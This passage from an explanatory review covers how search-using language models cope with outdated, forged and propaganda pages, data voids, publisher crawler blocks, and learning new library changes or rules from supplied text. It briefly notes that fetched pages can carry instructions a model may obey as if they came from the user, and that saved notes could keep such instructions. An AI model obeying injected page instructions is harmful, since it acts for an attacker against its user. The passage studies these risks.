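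This differs from the results of Ouyang and colleagues, who found that outdated text did far more harm than text on a similar subject. But their similar passages did not contain a competing answer, while Hu and colleagues chose pages that did. The models in the two studies are also about two years apart, and newer models appear better at discarding a page because of its date.

Models seem to rely heavily on dates and addresses. Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of the correct pages and the outdated ones, leaving the text unchanged, and accuracy fell by 7.3 points. When they swapped the web addresses of the correct and the fabricated pages, it fell by 23.6 points. These drops show that models often followed a misleading label despite the text, even where other documents could have exposed it. Models are not wrong to use dates and addresses, since a sensible human reader would also give weight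 to a date or a familiar address.

Some questions in the hardest mix may have had no discoverable answer, because a reader can't always tell a careful forgery from a genuine page. However, two people checked 30 questions and could identify the right answer in each. The hardest mix is also much worse than an ordinary search result, so the second and third rows of the table, which use distractors from the real web, are a better guide to everyday conditions.

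### Why two studies blame different steps

Kale reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Hu and colleagues. He sampled wrong answers about facts that had changed and traced only 7% to 16% of them to how models used the evidence, and the rest to poor queries or sources. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

The largest difference between the two studies may be how they classify the same error. Commercial search tools do not reveal every page they return or which ones the model used. If a model cited an outdated article, Kale's annotators could therefore label the error a source failure without knowing whether a current article was also in the results. Hu and colleagues had the full list of addresses. If the current article was on it, they would have tested the model again and perhaps labelled the error a distraction. Kale also recorded only the first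 error in each case, whereas Hu and colleagues tested how the model used evidence even when the search had failed.

The questions differ too. Kale removed any question that needed more than one lookup, leaving questions like who currently runs a company, which a model has little chance of getting wrong once it has a current page. Hu and colleagues chose questions that needed several steps or that strong models had already failed to answer correctly. A model answering these has to combine pages, and a wrong choice at any step can make the answer wrong.

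Kale also allowed only two searches, so a model that missed the right page had little chance to find it later. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 read about 41,000 tokens per question. More searching raises the chance that the context window contains the right page, but also that it contains several misleading ones.

The models also differed. Hu and colleagues diagnosed only the two best performers, both set to reason at length. Kale's four included two small models, and he left their settings at the default. A stronger model probably writes better queries, so a larger share of its remaining errors would come at the last step.

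Search quality still matters a lot in Hu and colleagues' data. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's search, 41.0% with an outside service called Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. The last two scores are below the 48.6% it reached with no search, so poor results apparently led it to abandon answers it knew. The finding that most failures come after retrieval describes the failures that remain when a strong model uses its best search tool.

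Suzgun and colleagues' test on same-day news fits this account. Few outdated pages contradict a new report, and only 3% of the errors in that test came from misreading the right page. Hu and colleagues might have blamed distraction for some of the errors where the search found a similar page with different details, if the right page was also among the results.

The results are mostly compatible. On simple questions, models fail mainly because they don't find or open the right page. On hard questions about changing facts, strong models fail mainly at choosing between the pages they have found. Giving models the correct pages for the questions they failed in Kale's study, as Hu and colleagues did in theirs, would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from labelling.

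### Which remedies helped

Hu and colleagues tried three ways of handling the documents before the model answered.

- *Reranking* gives each document a score for relevance and multiplies it by a weight for age, then keeps the top ten. A document dated a year before the end of the year in question gets half the weight of a new one, and a document two years older gets a sixteenth.
- *Filtering* has the model read all the documents first and list those that are relevant, current and trustworthy. A second run answers from that list.
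- *Structured comparison* has the model record the answer each document supports and its evidence. A second run compares these records and chooses.

The table shows GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy with each method, compared with reading everything at once.

| Method | Outdated pages | Outdated pages and pages answering a different question | All four kinds, addresses shown | All four kinds, addresses hidden |
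|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading everything at once | 64.6% | 55.6% | 43.1% | 34.0% |
| Reranking | 62.5% | 54.9% | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Filtering | 62.5% | 52.8% | 57.6% | 43.1% |
| Structured comparison | 62.5% | 56.9% | 35.4% | 34.7% |

Filtering raised accuracy by 14.5 points on the hardest documents when addresses were visible and by 9.1 points when they were hidden. Qwen3.8-27B gained 15.9 and 8.4 points, respectively. These gains suggest models can judge documents better than they do when simply asked to answer. Hu and colleagues give two conflicting sets of filtering results for GLM-4.7-Flash, one showing a gain and the other a loss.

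Reranking did not help GPT-5.4 mini, probably because a distractor about the right subject with a recent date scores well on both things that reranking measures. Structured comparison lowered accuracy by almost eight points when all four kinds of distractor were present and the addresses were shown, and made no clear difference otherwise. No method brought accuracy back to the 70.8% that the model reached with the correct pages alone.

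When the distractors came only from the real web, none of the three clearly beat reading everything at once. The differences for GPT-5.4 mini were at most three points, or four questions out of 144. Filtering also requires a separate run to read the documents before answering, which adds to the cost. Filtering therefore seems worth using where forged or redated pages are likely, but of doubtful value for ordinary searches.

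A simpler measure is to repeat the user's question, which in a long search comes before everything the model fetches. Walters and colleagues took cases where a model had failed to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, and repeated the full prompt after each page the model opened. This corrected 41 of 157 failures (26%), but the rate ranged from under 5% to 57% depending on the model.

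## What happens when the web is unreliable or closed to AI systems?

A search-assisted answer draws on a few pages, so one bad page can determine the answer. When the models Lai and Huang tested had no information about an event, they usually repeated the claims in a single invented report. In pretraining, the same report would be one document among trillions of tokens, and developers also remove some bad sources beforehand. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* that the French AI company Mistral filters disinformation sites out of its training data.

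Training data dilutes falsehoods only when they are rare. Lin and Blachez cite a May 2026 study in *Nature* which found that almost a quarter of the text about Chinese political leaders and institutions in a widely used open training dataset overlapped substantially with state-coordinated phrasing. A model can learn phrasing repeated that often and keep it until developers retrain it, whereas a bad search result affects only the answers that draw on it.

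Fetched pages can also contain instructions aimed at the model, which it may follow as if they came from the user.

### Fewer refusals, more answers of both kinds

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests about ten leading chatbots on ten false claims circulating online. For each claim, it asks a neutral question, asks a question that assumes the claim is true, and makes a request as someone who wants to spread it. It counts how often the chatbots repeat the claims, correct them or decline to answer.

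NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots it tested repeated false claims in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search, which lets chatbots answer questions they used to decline but exposes them to unreliable pages.

The rise looks less steady when the months in between are included. The table adds the share of corrections from NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) and results for two more months from NewsGuard (2025) and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column leaves out refusals.

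| Month | Repeated the claim | Declined to answer | Corrected the claim | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Between July and August 2025, the share of answers that repeated falsehoods rose by 15 points. The chatbots are unlikely to have changed that much in a month, so the rise probably comes largely from which ten claims NewsGuard chose. If NewsGuard had compared August 2024 with July 2025, it would have found a rise of only two points. The fall in refusals is much clearer than any trend in errors. Because chatbots now answer almost everything, users get more corrections as well as more falsehoods.

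Search also can't be the whole explanation. Perplexity was a search service in both 2024 and 2025, but according to the technology news site The Decoder, it corrected every false claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later.

AI systems still repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). Ordinary users probably see fewer false claims than these figures suggest, because a third of the prompts imitate people trying to generate falsehoods. NewsGuard sells data on the reliability of news, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

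### Chatbots compared with search results

Search engines can also mislead people who use them instead of chatbots. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR, with NewsGuard's help, compared six chatbots with web access and four search engines in July 2026. The researchers asked each of them two questions about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

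The chatbots corrected the false narratives about three quarters of the time. They did not challenge the narratives in 12 of 180 responses (7%; Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). NPR counted a search engine as failing when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood, which happened on 18 of 120 pages (15%). One of the four search engines was Yandex, which is Russian and may account for some of those failures.

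The AI summaries that search engines show above their links did worse than the links. Google's summaries appeared for all but three questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context and links.

### Breaking news and thinly covered subjects

Researchers use the term *data void* for a subject on which a search finds few reliable pages. Breaking news creates temporary data voids because a false claim can spread within minutes, while reporters need hours or days to check it. NewsGuard blamed such delays for many of the errors in June 2025. Ranking makes this worse because a page that promotes a false claim uses the same words as a question about it, so it may be the best match in the index until someone publishes a correction.

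From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about a claim shortly before publishing a fact check of it, then asked again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in the first five months. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, and all three corrected themselves after the fact check came out.

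Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II Moon mission. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was mayor of New York. He had taken office in January, so Grok may have relied on older stored knowledge.

Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate. Most of the errors concerned pictures or videos, which are harder to look up than written claims. Google objected that the charity had used outdated models through a developer channel, and OpenAI objected that it had not tested the ordinary ChatGPT.

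Chatbots did better in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which covers 22 questions asked daily for ten weeks, including some on voter identification and asylum support. None repeated the main misinformation on the sensitive subjects, although some presented outdated rules or figures as current. British official and news sites publish a great deal on these subjects.

Other voids last much longer. Lin and Blachez tested 11 chatbots in English and Mandarin on ten false claims favourable to China, five about Taiwan and five about Western countries. The table shows how often the chatbots repeated the claims, excluding results from prompts written in the voice of a propagandist.

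| Subject of the claim | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| All claims | 24% | 33% |

Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news, which leaves Chinese state media as the main source. The subject made more difference than the language. But with only five claims on each side, one unusually persuasive falsehood could account for part of the gap. The products listed also include Gemini 2.0 and Grok-2, which Google and xAI had long since replaced.

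A study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and his colleagues provides more direct evidence. According to Abu-Fadel, the models they tested rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of the others. Fact-checkers don't choose claims at random, so the unchecked ones may have been harder to judge for other reasons. But Full Fact's results suggest that the fact checks explain at least some of the difference, since several models changed their answers and cited the new articles.

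### Do planted pages change the answers?

Some governments run networks of sites that publish false stories in bulk. NewsGuard argues that their operators exploit chatbots' readiness to answer news questions. There is good evidence that chatbots retrieve these pages. When asked about an invented petition with eight million signatures against Taiwan's president, Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews. The French government's agency on foreign interference has linked AmigoNews and 12 other fake news sites to Chinese state media employees. In the Mandarin part of Lin and Blachez's test, chatbots cited the Chinese sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) describes a similar problem in Europe.

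A chatbot may cite propaganda in order to reject it, so a citation doesn't show that the page changed the answer. When NPR asked how many people had signed the petition, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. However, NPR found that Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones. Those sites may have misled Claude, or little else may have been available on the questions it failed.

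It is much less clear that publishing in bulk gives propagandists an advantage with chatbots in particular. If it did, chatbots should cite state-run sites more often than search engines list them, but NPR found largely similar rates. All its questions were in English, though, and Lin and Blachez's results suggest the problem is worse in Mandarin. The evidence is consistent with planted pages doing most of their harm in data voids. A false story about a shelled monastery competes with hundreds of news reports, while one about a petition in Taiwan may have few competitors.

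Language models have made misleading web pages easier to write. NPR says that at least one pro-Kremlin site has published more articles since its operators began using generative AI, and NewsGuard lists AI-written content farms among the sources that mislead chatbots. Neither reports what share of search results is AI-written. AI-written pages can be accurate, but one operator can now publish the same claim on many sites in different words. A model that compares its search results may then treat these pages as independent confirmation.

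Better sources should help. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that supplying selected evidence was the most promising remedy in a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. Choosing those sources is difficult in practice. Mistral says its chatbot relies on vetted websites and blocks untrustworthy ones, yet it repeated 38% of the false claims in Lin and Blachez's test. In Mandarin, it cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua to confirm the petition.

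### Ordinary questions about the news

The largest test of everyday news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions based on real audience searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 responses without knowing which assistant had written each one.

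At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of responses. Problems with sources were the most common, at 31%, and included links that did not support the claim or no links at all. Another measure, significant errors of fact or quotation, stood at 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its responses, compared with 30% to 37% for the others, which raised the average considerably. In one case it based an answer about Elon Musk on a satirical radio programme and linked to an unrelated newspaper video.

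The assistants did worse on changing stories than on settled facts. Sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused to answer 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in a smaller BBC study a few months earlier. Over the same period, the share of responses in which BBC journalists found significant problems fell from 51% to 37%.

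The broadcasters were judging how companies used the broadcasters' own work. Each prompt also asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which probably caused some of the sourcing problems. The 20% figure is therefore the better guide to how often users got wrong information, though it describes models from early 2025. The newer models that Suzgun and colleagues tested did well on same-day news in February 2026, but that test checked one fact per question, not the whole response.

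The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still quoted the 2025 figures.

### Publishers that block AI crawlers

Many of these broadcasters normally block AI companies' crawlers. They lifted the blocks only for the test, so the assistants had better access to their reporting than usual.

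The simplest way for a site to block unwanted crawlers is to list them in a file called robots.txt, though a crawler can ignore it. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), written by two of the researchers behind the same-day news test, shows how much the effect of blocking varies between chatbots. Every question in that test came from a BBC article. The BBC enforces its robots.txt rules and has threatened legal action against companies that copy its work without permission.

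| Model | Responses citing the BBC | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 28.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.9% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.1% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 69% |

Losing access to one major publisher seems to do little harm when others report the same facts. Gemini 3 Flash did as well as Grok 4 with a quarter as many BBC citations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 90% of questions correctly without citing the BBC at all. The harm is probably greater for local reporting that no other outlet carries. If reliable publishers block crawlers and propaganda sites do not, blocking could also create data voids.

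Publishers have a financial reason to block AI systems, because a chatbot can give readers the news without sending them to the publisher's site. According to Stanford HAI, news executives surveyed by Oxford's Reuters Institute expect visits from Google search to fall by 43% over three years.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites in July 2025, though site owners can still let them in. It also began testing a system called pay per crawl, in which a site replies to a crawler's page request with a price and sends the text only if the crawler agrees to pay.

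Publishers' blocks on AI crawlers can hinder training as much as search. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for the two purposes, so a publisher can admit one and refuse the other. A publisher that wants visitors has a reason to admit the search crawler, since a search answer can link to its site. A new block can stop a search tool from opening a page the same day, but it doesn't remove text that a developer has already collected for training.

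### Licences and lawsuits

Some publishers sell access. The New York Times agreed in May 2025 to let Amazon train models on its articles and show summaries and short extracts in products such as Alexa. The Washington Post's agreement with OpenAI, announced a month earlier, lets ChatGPT show summaries, quotations and links. A licence for display alone helps a company answer questions about today's news but gives it no right to train its next model on the articles.

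The New York Times has also sued OpenAI and Microsoft, in December 2023, mainly over training, and Perplexity, in December 2025, over articles that the service fetches and reproduces in its answers. In a separate case brought by book authors, an American judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books. The ruling does not settle whether a search product may reproduce a news story on the day it appears.

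### Losing access to a search index

Search also needs an index, and few companies have one that covers most of the web. WebGPT used Bing, and for years any developer could buy Bing's results through an API. Microsoft closed that API in August 2025 and directed customers to a service in its own cloud that passes Bing results to a model without giving the developer the raw list. Developers running open models on their own computers therefore have to find another supplier.

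Some suppliers copy results from Google's pages, which has also led to lawsuits. In October 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Perplexity and several data companies, including SerpApi, accusing them of taking Reddit posts from Google's results. Google sued SerpApi two months later, alleging that it had evaded software meant to stop automated copying. If courts restrict this copying, developers without their own index will depend more on independent search companies or on the large AI companies' tools.

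How much that matters depends on the replacement search tool. Braintrust found You.com at least as accurate as OpenAI's search on recent news, but on Hu and colleagues' harder questions, GPT-5.4 did worse with Tavily than without search.

Losing a search interface hinders training much less than it hinders a model that searches the web to answer questions. Pretraining crawlers download pages directly, and even reinforcement learning that teaches a model to search can use a fixed collection of documents, as Search-R1 did with Wikipedia.

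## Can looking things up replace training when the new thing is a skill?

The tests described so far asked for facts, such as who won an election or who runs a company. But some of the new things a model may need after its training cutoff are skills. A programmer may need code that uses last month's rewrite of a library (a collection of ready-made functions that programs can call). A scientist may want to apply a method that came out last week.

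A model can copy a fact from a web page, but it usually can't copy a finished program for a particular user's data. To write one with a new library, it has to read the library's rules, work out which ones apply, and combine them in a case no page covers. How much it must learn from the page depends on how much the new skill differs from what it already knows. A model that programs well may need to look up only a few changes to use a rewritten library, but far more to use a new programming language.

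### A theorem about facts

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) makes the main theoretical case for looking things up. It proves that the number of weights in a model limits how many facts it can memorise but not how many it can look up.

In their definition, a fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, for example a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". A kind of model can memorise such facts if, for every possible assignment of values, some setting of its weights answers every question correctly. A model with W weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) settings, and every assignment needs a different one. Counting both sides gives a minimum size:

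W ≥ (N / b) · Σ log₂ V_a = c · F

N is the number of people, V_a is the number of possible values for attribute a, and the sum runs over the attributes. F is the number of facts, and c is the average number of bits per fact divided by b. Doubling the number of facts therefore doubles the minimum number of weights.

In the experiments, each invented person had a birthplace (7 possible values), birth date (16,800), address (213) and occupation (100). Specifying all four takes about 31 bits. Houliston and colleagues cite evidence that a weight holds only about 2 bits of factual knowledge in practice, so each person needs at least 16 weights, or about four per fact.

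In the other half of the theorem, Houliston and colleagues showed that a model that can query a database needs at most eight layers to answer every question. The model recognises which attribute the question is about, copies the person's name into a query, and copies out the value that comes back. The size it needs depends on the number of attributes, not on the number of people in the database.

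The proof assumes that every question follows a fixed pattern and that the database always returns the correct value, and web search guarantees neither. The minimum-size result also assumes that facts are unrelated, so that knowing one doesn't help to predict another. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

To test that, Houliston and colleagues trained tiny models, with 2,000 to 600,000 weights, and looked for the smallest that answered at least 95% of questions correctly. Models that had to memorise needed about eight more weights for each extra fact, twice the minimum estimated above. Models with a database also needed more weights at first, but the number stopped rising at about 1,000 facts. Below that, they memorised the answers despite having the tool, and did badly on databases they had not seen. Above it, they learned to write a query,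 which worked on any database of the same form.

The limit matters less for today's largest models than it may seem. At four weights per fact, a model with a trillion weights could hold about 250 billion such facts if it stored nothing else, so lack of space isn't why models miss last week's news. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that, across 38 models, recall improved with both model size and how often the topic appeared in the training data.

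### Why the theorem does not cover skills

Lookup works in this proof because the database already stores the answer under the name in the question. A skill has no such list of answers. If someone asks for a program to merge two hospitals' appointment records, for example, the model has to work out a new one.

The limit on memorising facts doesn't apply to skills either. Each unrelated fact takes up more space, but a rule, such as the method for long multiplication, can cover an unlimited number of cases in a fixed amount of space. Houliston and colleagues saw a mild form of this effect. Their models needed fewer weights to memorise the same number of facts when members of the same family shared most of their attributes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) divides a model's weights into those that hold facts, those that hold procedures such as reasoning and tool use, and those that hold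 language. It argues that better training methods can fit procedures and language into fewer weights, but not facts.

In the experiments, training had also taught the models with a database to write queries, a skill stored in their weights. The theorem therefore compares facts stored in weights with facts retrieved using a skill stored in weights, not two ways of acquiring the skill.

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, make that comparison and favour the weights, under a condition. They consider k concepts and a new rule for combining any two of them, such as a hospital's new protocol for pairs of drugs. One system stores worked examples and shows the most relevant ones to a model whose weights stay fixed. It answers correctly for any pair it has stored, and for other pairs it is right at most a share a of the time. To reach an overall accuracy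 t, it needs at least this many examples:

n ≥ (t − a) / (1 − a) · k(k − 1) / 2

With 100 drugs there are 4,950 pairs. If the model gets half of the unfamiliar pairs right and the hospital wants 90% accuracy, the system must store 3,960 examples, or 80% of all pairs. A model trained on the examples may need far fewer if the rule is simple, because the number of examples needed then depends on the complexity of the rule rather than the number of pairs.

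The theorem requires a to stay below t. If the model can work out the rule from a few examples, or if the stored text states the rule, as software documentation does, a may reach 90% and the minimum disappears. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that anyone can measure a on pairs the model has not seen. They also cite comparisons that favour training on some tasks and supplied text on others. They have not tested the theorem on leading models. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model can reliably apply a rule it has read.

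### A function that changes its name

Suppose a programmer asks a model whose training data ends in 2023 for code that counts how many exam marks fall into each of ten bands. Many programs in that data call `scipy.histogram`, a function in the Python library SciPy, so the model writes `scipy.histogram(marks, bins=10)`. SciPy's developers have since removed that name, so the program stops with an error.

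The error shows that the name is wrong but doesn't give the right one, so the model may guess another plausible name or try to install an older SciPy. If the harness instead finds the release note and puts it into the context window, the model can read that it should use `numpy.histogram`, from the related library NumPy. It changes one word and the program runs. The model can use the new name for the rest of the conversation, but its weights haven't changed, so it may write the old name in the next conversation unless the harness supplies the note again.

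SciPy's change resembles a fact more than a skill, because the function still takes the same inputs. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 270 changes of several kinds from Python libraries released after December 2023. Of these, 45 removed or discouraged a function and named a replacement, 128 altered a function's name, inputs or output, and 97 added a new function. The researchers gave 11 models a short description of each change and asked for a working example.

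On average, models tried to use the updated function in 74.6% of the examples. Only 42.6% of those attempts ran, so models produced running code that used the update in roughly a third of all examples. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.4%. Asking models to reason before writing or to check their code afterwards raised it by about 11 points, and checking helped more.

Ashik and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to a conflict between the documentation and the old version in the model's weights, but this is probably only part of the explanation. Among the examples that failed to use the update, 16.4% called the old version, while 42.1% left out the updated function. Among those that used the update but didn't run, the errors included wrong inputs (26.6%) and invented behaviour (16%). More than a third of the changes were new functions, which had no old version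 to conflict with. The models, which included the early CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, were also weak by current standards, so some of their code would probably have failed anyway.

Current models write much better code. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report on the Ruby on Rails website that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 58 of 63 runs on real tasks in that web framework. Rails dates from 2004 and its code is all over the web, so this result mostly measures skill learned in pretraining. It does suggest that a strong model can apply a lot of general programming ability to a changed library, and so has less to learn from the documentation. No comparable test measures how the newest models handle library changes made after their training cutoffs, with and without documentation.

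Coding has an advantage over most other skills because a harness can run the code and detect many of the mistakes. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a system that combines this with lookup. One component filters the documentation, another writes code using only the import statements and usage patterns found there, and the last steps compile the code and check it against the request. This should catch most renamed functions, but it is less likely to catch a function that keeps its name and now returns something slightly different, because the program still runs. The model may not look up such a function at all, because it learned the old behavior in training. Phukan and colleagues found the same weakness in recommendations, where models often did not check whether a well-known person was still alive.

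Lookup has an advantage over training when projects use different versions of the same library. *LibEvoBench* (2026) covers 29 library versions and takes its test items from public projects that fix a library at a particular version. A project still on an old version needs the old function name, so a model trained to prefer the new name would break the project's code. A harness can read which version the project uses and fetch the matching documentation.

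### Learning a rule system from supplied text

A rewritten library still resembles other libraries. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, based on 500 texts that experts wrote to contain knowledge models could not have learned in pretraining. Some describe invented things, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language. Others alter real material or come from very specialised or recent sources. The texts and instructions average about 10,400 tokens, and the longest reach 65,000.

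The experts wrote 1,899 tasks about these texts, each with a checklist averaging 16.6 requirements. GPT-5.1 graded the answers, marking one correct only if it met every requirement. In a sample, human reviewers agreed with more than 90% of its judgements. Without the text, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks. The table shows the percentage that each of three models, out of the ten tested, solved with the text.

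| What the text contains | Example | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised knowledge | The law of an invented country | 25.3 | 23.7 | 15.5 |
| A system of rules | A new game or programming language | 23.7 | 19.0 | 17.7 |
| A procedure | The manual for a new product | 23.8 | 22.6 | 16.4 |
| Data or a simulated world | Measurements from which the model must find a law | 18.1 | 15.1 | 10.1 |
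| All tasks | | 23.7 | 21.1 | 15.8 |

GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score of the ten models. Supplying the text raised the models' success rate from almost zero to a modest level, in tests where they didn't have to find the right page themselves. They did worst, averaging 11.8%, when they had to work out the rule from data, which is the closest of the tasks to learning a new research method. They did much better at applying written regulations, where GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of tasks, than at working with new mathematical systems, where most models solved fewer than 15%.

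One task supplied the documentation of a fictional drone service and asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods. The user insisted on skipping safety checks with a function that was not in the documentation. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its plan left out the required request for airspace clearance and didn't specify which drone to send or where. It met two of the four requirements.

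A programmer who forgot the clearance request would also have failed, but the drone example shows how strict the scoring is. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. In 281 tasks it missed exactly one requirement, and three quarters of those misses concerned local rules about how to answer, such as a prescribed label or a required check. In one example, a model has to notice a missing number in a sequence of events and record it with an exact warning phrase, and it fails if it finds the gap but leaves out the phrase.

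Nearly all of these rules were in the supplied text, but a model could infer only 23% of them from the user's question. This probably explains why the twelve existing methods that Zhong and colleagues tried, including several that fetch relevant passages, gained less than a point over giving GPT-5.1 the whole text. A search for passages related to the question tends to miss a rule that the question doesn't mention.

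Zhong and colleagues raised scores by having the model list every requirement it could find in the text, write an answer, check the answer against the list and repair it. GPT-5.1's score rose from 22.6% to 28.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%. When asked to list requirements, the model found 94% of those on the official checklists, so it could usually understand the rules but did not reliably apply them while also working on the task.

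In October 2026, *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) still gave 28.1% as the best reported result on CL-bench. That result comes from a 2025 model, and newer models may well score higher. The paper also tests a method of learning from text in which copies of a model practise on a document and write down a skill for later use. On a companion set of tasks about everyday life, the method used 2.4 to 3.1 million tokens per task, nearly all of them for practice. That many tokens would make sense for a manual that thousands of people use, but hardly for a single question.

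### Are a long context window and good notes enough?

A harness can carry what a model has learned into later conversations by saving notes and reloading them. With *continual learning*, the model would instead update its weights from experience while people use it. AI researchers disagree about how necessary continual learning is.

Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, points out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that an industry of firms builds practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He argues that if AI companies were close to a system that learns as people do, nobody would need to train these skills in advance, because the system could pick them up on the job.

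In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive said that practice environments are meant to give a model enough variety to handle skills it has never practised, as pretraining does with text, rather than to teach it every skill. He also thinks that models learn well inside a long context window. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and Amodei compared learning from them to human learning on the job, only "a little weaker and a little short term". He thinks broad training and a long window together "may just be enough" for most of what he expects AI to do.

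Amodei's best example is programming. A new employee may need six months to learn a company's code, while a model can read the code into its context window and start work. He said that customers rarely complain that the model doesn't know their code.

Patel replied that programming is an unusual case because the code records most of what a newcomer has to learn. His video editors, by contrast, spend months learning his taste and his audience's. He said language models do a passable job of choosing clips from a transcript, but he cannot coach them over time as he would an employee. Amodei answered that a capable model could study the earlier interviews, the history of edits and the audience's reactions, and ask Patel's staff questions.

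They disagree partly about whether text can capture what people learn at work, and partly about whether a model can use that much text well. If an editor takes in 30,000 tokens of conversation and feedback each working day, the total after six months is nearly four million tokens, about four times what a million-token context window can hold. Notes could compress this, but whoever writes them must know in advance which details will matter.

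Evidence on long texts partly supports Patel. All the models that Dou and colleagues examined solved fewer CL-bench tasks as the input grew longer. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on texts of 128,000 tokens or more. Several did quite well on the basic tasks, but every model's scores fell sharply as the tasks became harder. Amodei replies that a model gets worse at long texts when its developers trained it on shorter ones, which he calls an engineering problem. He may be right, but then longer windows would also depend on more training.

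Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* gives Amodei some support. It measures whether systems improve over a sequence of related tasks, and has 301 tasks in six sequences. In an early ranking of 12 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6, learning only in its context window, came first with an average reward of 0.196. The same model in Claude Code, a more elaborate harness, scored 0.185 and cost more. The difference is small, and the ranking compares ways of supplying context, so it doesn't show how a model that updated its weights would do.

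Managing notes may itself be a skill that benefits from training. In *Context Language Models* (2026), models edit their own context windows as they work. On a benchmark of difficult searches, a version built on Qwen3.5-9B scored 39.9%, against 37.7% for a harness that summarised earlier text. The larger Qwen3.6-27B edited its context almost twice as often on programming tasks, which suggests that better models use this ability more.

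Xu and colleagues see a role for both approaches. People can inspect, correct and delete notes, which is much harder with weights. But a harness that saves notes automatically could also save a malicious instruction from a web page, which would affect later conversations. Training on new experience has its own risks, including damage to older abilities. They propose keeping particular cases and changing information in an external store, and training into the weights only what will stay useful long enough to justify the cost and risk. By that standard, information about a library that changes every few months belongs in documentation, while a new programming language that people will use for years is a good candidate for the next round of training.

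## How well can new facts be trained into an existing model?

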